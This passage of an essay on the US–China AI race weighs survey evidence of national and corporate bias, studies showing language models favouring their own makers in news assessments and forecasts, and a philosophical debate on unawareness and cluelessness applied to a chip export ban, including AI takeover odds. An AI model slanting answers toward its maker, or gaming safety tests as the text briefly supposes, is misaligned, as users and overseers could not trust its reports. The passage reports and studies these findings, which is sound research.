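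The European Union's reputation depends less on its own citizens, with median trust at 54% in the nine member countries surveyed and 48% elsewhere. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 55% trust their own country, hardly more than the 53% who trust the European Union. No European company is close to leading in AI, so these results mainly support giving European governments real power within a coalition. Lin and Ralston also note that many Indo-Pacific countries don't share the American appetite for zero-sum competition with China. A person in Jakarta could agree that the United States would be the better leader and still oppose a race.

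Americans' trust in their government depends partly on party. With Trump in office, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. National pride also doesn't explain what Americans think about who is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race*, and eMarketer's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* reports that 36% thought China was more advanced, while only 12% thought the United States was. Most evidence suggests that the United States is ahead. People who wrongly believe that their country is losing may accept more risk to catch up, even if they don't overestimate its virtues.

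### What experts think

The 2019 survey of AI researchers mentioned in the last section covered 524 people who had published at leading conferences. They had little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook to develop AI in the public interest, and moderate trust in most other Western technology companies. A preference for the West could explain the low trust in Chinese companies, but not the low trust in Facebook. The researchers trusted international and scientific organisations most, though scientists may be biased towards scientific organisations.

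Experts' trust in AI companies also varies with where they work. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in 2024. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so company staff weren't more trusting in general.

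The 21-point gap has at least three possible causes. People may come to think well of whoever pays them, sceptics may avoid company jobs, or company staff may know about good practices that outsiders can't see. A survey that followed the same people as they changed jobs would help separate these causes. If researchers became more confident in companies soon after joining one, and lost that confidence soon after leaving, bias would be a more likely explanation than inside knowledge.

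### Bias in language models

People now ask AI systems about politics, so a model's bias could spread to millions of users. Some models favour the company that made them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers, but there was no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The bias was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean wholly favourable answers about xAI and wholly unfavourable ones about everyone else. A user would probably not notice a bias of that size in a single conversation.

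The bias can also affect forecasts. In *Value Leakage* (2026), three Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user named another company. Two OpenAI models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the investment was in Google.

Researchers can tell a language model that it belongs to a different company, which is easier than changing a person's employer for an experiment. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) did this and found that models preferred whichever company they were told was theirs. The effect was more than one standard deviation. That is several times larger than the bias people showed in the cooperation games, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

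National bias is less consistent. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models imaginary disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They compared seven small models before and after *post-training*, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. Six of the seven shifted towards the position Bladon and Bent expected from the maker's country or region, but that could easily happen by chance. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly neutral to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1, and no other model ended up clearly favouring China. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the questions were in French.

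In a larger test, a model's nationality made no clear difference. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, and varied the countries involved. When one party would take power from another, the odds that a model refused were 16% lower if the United States was the loser than if it was the winner. American and Chinese models both had this bias. They were somewhat more willing to help the United States gain power when nobody else lost any. The differences in refusal rates were small. The models' step-by-step reasoning was also switched off, so the results may not apply to models that think before answering.

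A senator who wants advice on the chip ban could reasonably consult models from different countries, but their agreement would be weak evidence if they share a bias. Asking a model to be fair may not help much. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh et al., 2025) found that simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect on how models judged historical disputes between countries.

### The debunking argument

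A *debunking argument* is an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. In this case, growing up in the United States led an American to think it should lead. She would think China should lead if she had grown up in China. Where she grew up has no bearing on which country would lead better, so she has no good reason for her belief.

This argument can lower the weight of her opinion, but it can't show that she is wrong. Suppose an American has a 90% chance of saying that the US is the better leader if it is, and a 70% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts at 50% and hears one American say so should move only to about 56%. Hearing a thousand more adds little if they all share the same bias. An American who says that China would be the better leader is much more informative, because the chance of hearing this is 30% if it is true and only 10% if it is false. Hearing it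 should lower the probability that the US is the better leader from 50% to 25%.

Bias towards one's own country is no reason to discount evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. People in third countries can check that China's government jails critics and allows no opposition party to replace it, and that the American Congress did less to restrain the president in 2025 than before. An American who relies on facts like these may still be biased, but the bias matters less because someone without it could use the same facts.

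An American might hold different views if she had grown up in China, but how much this should make her doubt her current views depends on whether she would have had equally good evidence there. Someone who grew up in a town where everyone believed the Earth was flat would probably believe it too, but this gives the rest of us no reason to doubt that it is round. Chinese censorship makes it harder for people in China to read criticism of their government, so their disagreement is a weaker reason for her to change her mind about how that government treats its critics. It is a better reason to reconsider her views on American conduct abroad, which people in China may know more about than she does. She also can't dismiss everyone who disagrees as misinformed, since Chinese readers could say the same about her.

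The argument is strongest where evidence is scarce. Nobody has seen how either government would behave with a decisive strategic advantage, or what its citizens would value after long reflection. People have to rely on general impressions, which loyalty can affect more easily than it affects beliefs about documented facts. So someone's estimate of the chance that China would jail dissidents may be fairly reliable even if their estimate of v in the simple model, the value of a future under each country's present institutions, mostly reflects bias.

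### Distrusting one's own side

Some people have the opposite bias, perhaps because they dislike the party in power, resent a former employer or want to avoid sounding nationalistic. A person who thinks Chinese officials would hide a dangerous AI accident might wonder if this is just prejudice. But the treatment of Li Wenliang is evidence that they would, and she shouldn't discard that evidence because it favours her own country.

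Anyone who simply counts scandals will also be too harsh on the United States, where accidents are more likely to become public, and on companies that let outsiders inspect them, because more of their failures become known.

Criticism of one's own side is therefore good evidence only when it comes from people who don't criticise it out of habit. If a critic would call American leadership worse than Chinese leadership 80% of the time when that is true and 70% of the time when it is false, their saying so should barely change anyone's mind.

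### Testing for bias

A simple test for this bias is to swap the names of the countries or companies. An American who thought the Commerce Department was right to cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June could imagine Beijing giving Moonshot the same order. Researchers could test this more rigorously by giving two random groups the same description with different names. If 60% approve when the government is American and 40% when it is Chinese, the name accounts for 20 points. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because people also use the name to judge a government's record. Adding the same relevant record to both descriptions should shrink the reasonable part, and any gap that remains is more likely to be bias.

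Another test is to ask people in third countries, preferably ones with close ties to both powers or to neither. Questions about specific claims, such as whether each government keeps its treaties, are more useful than a general question about trust, which mostly measures whether people like a country. Someone choosing between laboratories could ask researchers who have worked at several of them and own shares in none.

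People can also write down in advance what would change their minds, since it is easy to find excuses for one's own side after the event. A donor who favours an American lead might commit to reconsidering if a president ignored a Supreme Court ruling or refused to leave office in January 2029. Someone who backs Anthropic might commit to reconsidering if it released a model that its own outside evaluators had called too dangerous. A person who can't think of anything that would change their mind probably wasn't convinced by evidence about how the two sides behave.

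People should judge their own country or company by the same standard as its rivals. Many Americans dismiss Xi's promise to share the benefits of AI because he wants the support of the governments he is addressing. By that standard, they should also be wary of promises that American companies make while selling shares or lobbying for chip controls. People often judge rivals by what they could do with more power, but their own side by what it intends to do. An American who fears what China could do with a two-year lead should also consider what a future US president could do with the same lead.

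## Whether the considerations can be weighed at all

Even an unbiased person would have to judge the chip ban without having thought of every possibility that matters, a condition called *unawareness*. Chinese alchemists seeking immortality discovered gunpowder, and they could hardly have imagined what guns and bombs would later do. A participant gave a version of this example in *AMA* (2026), an online question session with the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni. DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that because of unawareness, concern for the good of all beings gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other. If he is right, nobody can say whether an American lead in AI would be better for the far future than a Chinese one.

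### From unawareness to suspended judgement

DiGiovanni's argument is about the *impartial good*, which counts the welfare of every being equally, wherever and whenever it lives. It starts from the fact that we are unaware of many of the futures our actions could lead to. We have never imagined some of these futures, and we know others only through broad descriptions, such as "China leads in AI and keeps control of it". That description covers both a future in which the Party reforms in 2060 and one in which an immortal ruler designs billions of obedient minds. To give the description a single value, we would need to know how likely each future it covers is, including those nobody has described.

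DiGiovanni then argues that our best guesses don't correct for this precisely enough. We can trust our intuition when we understand how something works and have often succeeded at similar tasks. Nobody has such knowledge or experience of shaping a civilisation with superintelligence. People who try to improve the far future have also discovered considerations that may reverse their earlier conclusions. For example, early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI may have encouraged people to build it.

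Our credences should be imprecise, represented by a set of probability functions. Each function gives its own expected value, so estimates of value should be ranges. In DiGiovanni's view, no number in the range is the correct one, because our evidence doesn't favour any of them over the others.

He compares options using the *maximality rule*, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in the set. Andreas Mogensen had already used this rule in *Maximal Cluelessness* to question how people who want to do the most good set their priorities. Two options can be comparable even when their ranges of expected value overlap. Suppose the expected values of A's lead and B's lead are 0.6 and 0.5 on one function, and 0.3 and 0.2 on another. The ranges overlap, but A's lead is better on both functions. Two options are *incomparable*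 when each has the higher expected value on some of the functions.

DiGiovanni thinks our understanding is so limited that any two actions we could take today are probably incomparable. In *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (2026), he adds that this wouldn't mean nothing matters, since we could still have reasons to be honest or compassionate.

DiGiovanni argues that we have evidence about the effects we haven't thought of, but that it points in different directions. We therefore can't assume that the good and bad ones cancel out, as they do when someone helps an old lady across the road. Someone who discovers a new way the ban could backfire might expect to find more, but might also suspect that they found it only because they were looking for problems. One reader suggested updating in whichever direction the evidence points, but DiGiovanni thinks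 it is unclear which direction that is.

### Incomparable does not mean equal

If two options are exactly equal, any small improvement to one makes it better than the other. Suppose the chip ban and no ban are equally good, and the Senate finds an amendment that would certainly make the ban slightly better. The Senate should then pass the amended ban.

Now suppose the ban and no ban are incomparable because the ban changes the value of the future by +0.004 on one probability function and −0.002 on another. If the amendment adds 0.0005 on both, the effects become +0.0045 and −0.0015. The amended ban is better than the original on both functions, but still neither better nor worse than no ban overall. DiGiovanni gives the example of an open letter for pausing AI that grows from about 34,000 signatures to 40,000. The new signatures may be some evidence for a pause, but someone who had no idea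 whether a pause would help could reasonably still have no idea after seeing them.

Given this pattern, Congress could repeal the amended ban and later pass the original one. Neither step would replace an option with a worse one, since having no ban is incomparable with both versions, but Congress would end up with something worse than it started with. Some philosophers conclude that rational people must always be able to rank their options. DiGiovanni replies that this assumes people ignore the choices they have already made. Congress could remember that it once had the amended ban and refuse to pass the original.

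### The chip ban

Several considerations not yet discussed could reverse the case for the chip ban. Chinese developers who are short of chips may find ways to build powerful AI with less computing power. If they publish the results, terrorists could run dangerous systems on cheap hardware. The ban might also prevent a serious but survivable accident in China that would have frightened both governments into an agreement, and a later accident could then be worse. And if AI systems can suffer, which country would create the most of them could matter more than which has the better constitution.

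Any of these considerations could instead favour the ban. For example, we might not survive the accident. Considerations about space are even harder to weigh. If nobody from Earth settles other galaxies, aliens might, and we don't know whether they would use them better or worse than we would.

The table applies this uncertainty to the push in the simple model, which raises A's chance of leading from 70% to 75%. Each row is one probability function that a reasonable person might think the evidence allows. As before, q is the chance that people keep control of AI, and it starts at 80%.

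| Value if A's institutions govern | Value if B's institutions govern | Effect of the push on q, in percentage points | Effect of the push on the value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.0040 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 | +0.0014 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.0053 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.0066 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.0020 |

Four of the five functions favour A and the push. The fifth favours B, perhaps because it gives more weight to the possibility that A's voters would let companies exploit digital workers. Under the maximality rule, that one function is enough to make the push and doing nothing incomparable.

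The five results average +0.003, which favours the push, but this average depends on how many rows the table has. Splitting the last row into five slightly different versions would make the functions against the push outnumber those for it, without adding any new information. Giving each row equal weight also amounts to choosing one precise probability function, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to choose that one.

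His example is research on controlling AI systems. Suppose the research lowers the chance that AI takes over by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that benevolent people shape the future by 1 point. It also raises the chance that malevolent people do so by 0.1 points, and the remaining 0.9 points go to outcomes worth 0. On his scale, a future run by AI is worth 0.7 and one run by malevolent people −0.2. If a future run by benevolent people is worth 2, the research raises the expected value of the future by 0.0058. If it is worth only 0.2, the research lowers the expected value by 0.0122, even though it works as intended. In another version, the values stay the same but the research accidentally makes a takeover more likely, and its effect changes from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

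The chip ban raises both kinds of doubt, since an American lead might not be better and the ban might not produce one safely. DiGiovanni mentions a similar case, in which helping the United States win the AI race might spread liberal democratic values, but a greater risk of losing control of AI could outweigh that benefit.

### Acting on a best guess

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, held a competition in August 2026 for critiques of this argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that it attracted 76 essays. The judges could have awarded up to $50,000 for an outstanding essay, but none changed their minds significantly. Two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Mogensen, so this is only weak evidence that the critics failed.

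One objection, which DiGiovanni attributes to Richard Ngo, is that people also make everyday decisions without knowing all the possibilities. Someone who eats a sandwich hasn't ruled out every way it could kill them. DiGiovanni replies that our understanding is too coarse only when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Eating the sandwich is fine however we reasonably fill them in, but "China leads in AI" could be better or worse than "America leads in AI" depending on how we do so.

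Forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, so perhaps their guesses about the far future are slightly better than chance too. This would be enough to favour one option if there were no other evidence. DiGiovanni doubts that the skill carries over, and thinks it is unclear how to weigh such guesses against evidence that our intuitions are biased. A forecaster with a good record on Chinese chip production deserves some trust about whether the ban will slow China, but no forecaster has a record of predicting whether a policy leaves people better off a thousand years later.

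West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, describes unawareness as unfinished thinking. Someone who hears a new argument may already know all the relevant facts but not have put them together. On this view, we should give a precise estimate now and revise it as we think further. DiGiovanni, replying to a similar objection, says that a standard of rationality has to fit our actual situation. For example, we may someday work out how American and Chinese leadership compare, but a senator has to vote before then.

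In the question session, DiGiovanni and a questioner also disagreed about how often new considerations have reversed people's conclusions. DiGiovanni suggested the example of campaigns to help animals by discouraging people from eating beef. If their audience switched to chicken, many more animals would suffer, because a chicken provides far less meat than a cow. The questioner had known about this problem for years, and thought people working on the far future now mostly refine ideas they already had in 2016. DiGiovanni answered that people can know about a risk too vaguely to give it enough weight. But if the questioner is right, the history of the field is a weaker reason to expect more reversals.

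*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that finding a question hard is very different from concluding that nobody can form a reasonable judgement about it, however carefully they investigate. DiGiovanni's view is less extreme, because he thinks much more evidence and better theories could plausibly let us compare some actions, though he expects them to be very hard to get.

Others point out that a senator can't avoid affecting the far future by abstaining, but having to choose doesn't give her a reason for either choice. Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, considers a more practical version of this objection, which is that if the argument is right, we have no good reason to prefer any action, so we lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. This works only if the impartial good is the only thing that matters. If the senator also cares about keeping promises or about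 people alive today, assuming the argument is wrong could lead her to sacrifice those things for a benefit to the far future that she has no reason to expect.

### Where understanding becomes too coarse

Some comparisons about the far future seem easy. If one button would certainly end all unwanted suffering forever and another would certainly cause a catastrophe, we should press the first. Another entry in the competition starts from cases like this and makes them steadily more realistic. We should presumably also stop a superintelligence that is trying to kill everyone, even though there is a tiny chance that surviving the attack would have made humanity more careful. A later case is trying to persuade the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously, which could also make it more suspicious of Russia.

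We can construct a similar series of choices about who controls AI. The first is between a sadist and an elected parliament, where whichever we choose will certainly rule forever. The second is the same, except that either might lose power. The third is between two real governments, and the last is whether to pass a chip ban that slightly changes how likely each government is to lead. Most people would be confident about the first choice. A critic can ask DiGiovanni exactly where in the series we stop being able to compare the options.

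He can't name the exact point, but the two ends of the series may still differ. In the entry, which is written as a story, the character who explains the series isn't sure where to stop either, though she thinks it is well before any real choice people face. The series is most useful for showing which evidence would help. Better evidence about how the ban affects Chinese laboratories would make the last choice more like the one before it. Evidence about how governments behave with overwhelming power would help with the choice between governments.

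### One dissenting probability function

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding 2026), which shared second prize, objects to the maximality rule. Under that rule, a single function that ranks the options differently from the rest can eliminate an otherwise clear preference. Without the fifth row of the table, for example, the push would be definitely better than doing nothing. Vinding thinks one option can instead be better than another to some degree. One measure he suggests divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. A score of 1 means that the ranges only just touch.

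On the five functions in the table, the future is worth between 0.390 and 0.437 with the push and between 0.392 and 0.432 without it. The score favours the push very slightly, by about 0.04. If the lowest value with the push were 0.386 instead of 0.390, the score would favour doing nothing. DiGiovanni's main reply is that the ends of the ranges are vague, so we often can't say which option the measure favours. This is a serious problem for the push, but it would be a smaller one for options whose ranges are further apart.

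Jesse Clifton, the third judge, found another problem. The ranking can change when the same background event is added to both options. Suppose A's expected values on four functions are 1, −1, −1 and −1, and B's are 0, 0, 0 and −2. A has the higher midpoint. Now add an event worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 that happens whichever option we choose. A's values become 0, −2, 0 and 0, while B's become −1, −1, 1 and −1, so B has the higher midpoint. It would be strange if the case for the chip ban depended on a distant event that the ban couldn't affect. Vinding answers that this may be less strange than letting one function cancel a preference shared by all the others.

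The winning essay, Thornley (2026), *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, accepts imprecise credences but denies that all actions are incomparable. Suppose one bet pays 100 if some claim is true, another pays 100 if it is false, and a third option pays 40 for certain. If the claim's probability could be anything from 10% to 90%, neither bet is better than the certain 40 at every probability in that range. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets has an expected value of 50 whatever the probability is, so it is better than the certain 40.

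A half-hearted chip ban might be like the certain 40. If the ban did too little good where an American lead is better and too much harm where an American lead is worse, tossing a coin between a full ban and no ban would be better. But Thornley's method can't choose between a full ban and no ban if each is best on some probability function. Thornley would then pick the option that does best on the probabilities they would give if they had to name a number. Clifton replies that this option might be terrible on other probability functions, so the support for it is too weak to override other moral reasons. Thornley also conceded in the comments that a shortcut for identifying which options to rule out doesn't work.

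### Simulated agents that never act

Some critics argue that people who act on their best guesses do better. *The Learning Trap* (2026) tests this with simulated agents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and the person who submitted it reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, each agent had 500 chances to try one of ten projects or do nothing. About half of the projects were harmful, and agents learned from the results of those they tried. An agent with precise probabilities gained 661 units on average over 300 runs. Another agent, which had imprecise credences and chose at random among the options that no other option clearly beat, gained 670, not a meaningful difference. A third agent did nothing unless a project was good on every probability function it held. It never acted in any of the 300 runs, so it learned nothing and gained nothing.

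The second simulation removed the feedback. Across 200,000 single decisions, agents that acted on an arbitrary best guess did no better than a coin toss. A policy that determines who governs for thousands of years is more like this simulation than the first, because nobody can try it 500 times and compare the results.

The essay's last model allows for learning about an unfamiliar area. A familiar activity earns 1 unit per step, while exploring either reveals one that earns 2 or causes a single loss of 50. With ten steps left, exploring is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 84%, but with 500 steps left, 9% is enough. So even someone who thinks the chance could be anything from 15% to 90% should explore if there is enough time.

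DiGiovanni gave three replies. He never recommended doing nothing, because that is also incomparable with the alternatives. Exploring may reveal some new considerations but not all the ones that determine whether an action is good. And we don't know how much time we have, so the benefits of learning may come too late. The last reply matters especially for AI, because if the lasting decisions come within 20 years, an experiment with who leads could itself determine the result.

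### Leaving out the cosmic total

Clifton has proposed *bracketing*, which means deciding based on the effects we can evaluate and setting aside those we can't. For the chip ban, this might mean considering cyberattacks, repression and jobs over the next decade. The senator would then have reasons to vote one way or the other, but she would no longer be claiming to improve the far future as a whole.

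DiGiovanni objects that we could group the effects in many ways and get different answers. Impartial Partially, whose entry shared second prize, answers that we should start with individual people, because their lives are what go well or badly. On this view, if an action is better for someone and we can't say it is worse for anyone, we should take it. DiGiovanni found this appealing but doubts it gives much guidance. For example, giving money to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we can't tell how these effects balance. The chip ban has the same problem on a much larger scale.

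A shortlisted entry proposes counting only the welfare of beings who will exist, not the value of creating happy ones. We would no longer need to estimate how many good lives a galaxy could hold, and our main duty would be to avoid causing foreseeable, serious harm to whoever lives in the future. This makes some choices easier, but the entry acknowledges that we would still have to compare the suffering under different governments or AI systems. Someone who fears that either an American or a Chinese dictator might mistreat billions of digital minds would still not know which country's lead in AI to prefer.

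### Options that don't depend on choosing an actor

Some policies, such as making every leader more accountable, could do good whichever country or company leads. In an earlier example, the future is worth 0.5 under either country's ordinary government and 0.1 if someone seizes power. The chance of a seizure is 20% if A leads and 30% if B leads. With a 70% chance that A leads, the future's expected value is 0.408. If A passes a law that halves its own risk of a seizure, perhaps by requiring AI systems to refuse orders that help a coup, the expected value rises to 0.436.

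The law might also slow A down, but even if B changes nothing, the law does harm only if it lowers A's chance of leading from 70% to below 35%. It could also reduce the chance of keeping control of AI by up to about 6% of its starting value and still do good, compared with just under 1% for the push. These margins depend on the law working as well as the example assumes.

A larger margin doesn't defeat DiGiovanni's argument, because effects we haven't thought of could be larger still. The law might, for example, reassure people so much that they give AI control of the army sooner, or make leaders answer to voters who want to exploit digital minds. Someone who requires every reasonable probability function to agree can therefore still suspend judgement about the law. But if we accept degrees of support, as Vinding does, we have a better reason to favour the law than to favour the push.

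Spreading power among several projects avoids relying on one leader, but whether it is better depends on each project's chance of losing control of its AI, which is very hard to estimate. Suppose a single project has a 5% chance of losing control and a 20% chance that someone uses its AI to seize power. If the future is worth 0.42 on average at that seizure risk when the project keeps control, its expected value is 0.95 × 0.42, or about 0.399. With five projects, suppose the chance of a seizure falls to 10%, which raises the 0.42 to 0.46, but each project has its own 2% chance of losing control disastrously. The expected value is then 0.98⁵ × 0.46, or about 0.416, so spreading power is better. If each project's chance is 3%, the result is about 0.395 and a single project is better. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% risk from a 3% one. A coalition that shares control of one project would avoid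 multiplying the risk this way, but only if its members could restrain one another.

Delaying irreversible decisions is attractive for a different reason, since later generations may have thought of possibilities that we haven't. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) notes that DiGiovanni's own standard refers to what a better-informed judge would prefer, and suggests that we can reach that judge's verdict indirectly. Leaving a decision to people who will know more might be one way. For example, governments could agree not to claim resources in space for 50 years, whoever leads in AI.

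But as with a long reflection, whoever enforced the agreement would need a great deal of power. Delay could also give competition more time to eliminate generous values, or leave the decision to better-informed successors who care less. Vinding and DiGiovanni disagreed about the related strategy of building up knowledge and resources for later use. Vinding thinks unawareness counts in its favour, because much of its value comes from letting us act on considerations we discover later. DiGiovanni thinks its side effects on who gains lasting power could easily outweigh that benefit. Side effects are a stronger objection to a treaty that changes what every government may do than to a researcher quietly saving money and studying the problem, though DiGiovanni thinks we can't be sure about the researcher either.

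Two versions of the same policy may be easier to compare. Suppose Congress will pass the chip ban anyway and has to decide whether to make American companies spend some of the time they gain on safety testing. Both versions would restrict the same exports to China, so they would share many of the ban's unknown effects. The testing rule could still backfire if it slowed American companies too much or gave them false confidence in systems that had learned to pass the tests. Researchers could look for those problems within a few years, without first deciding whether an American or a Chinese future would be better.
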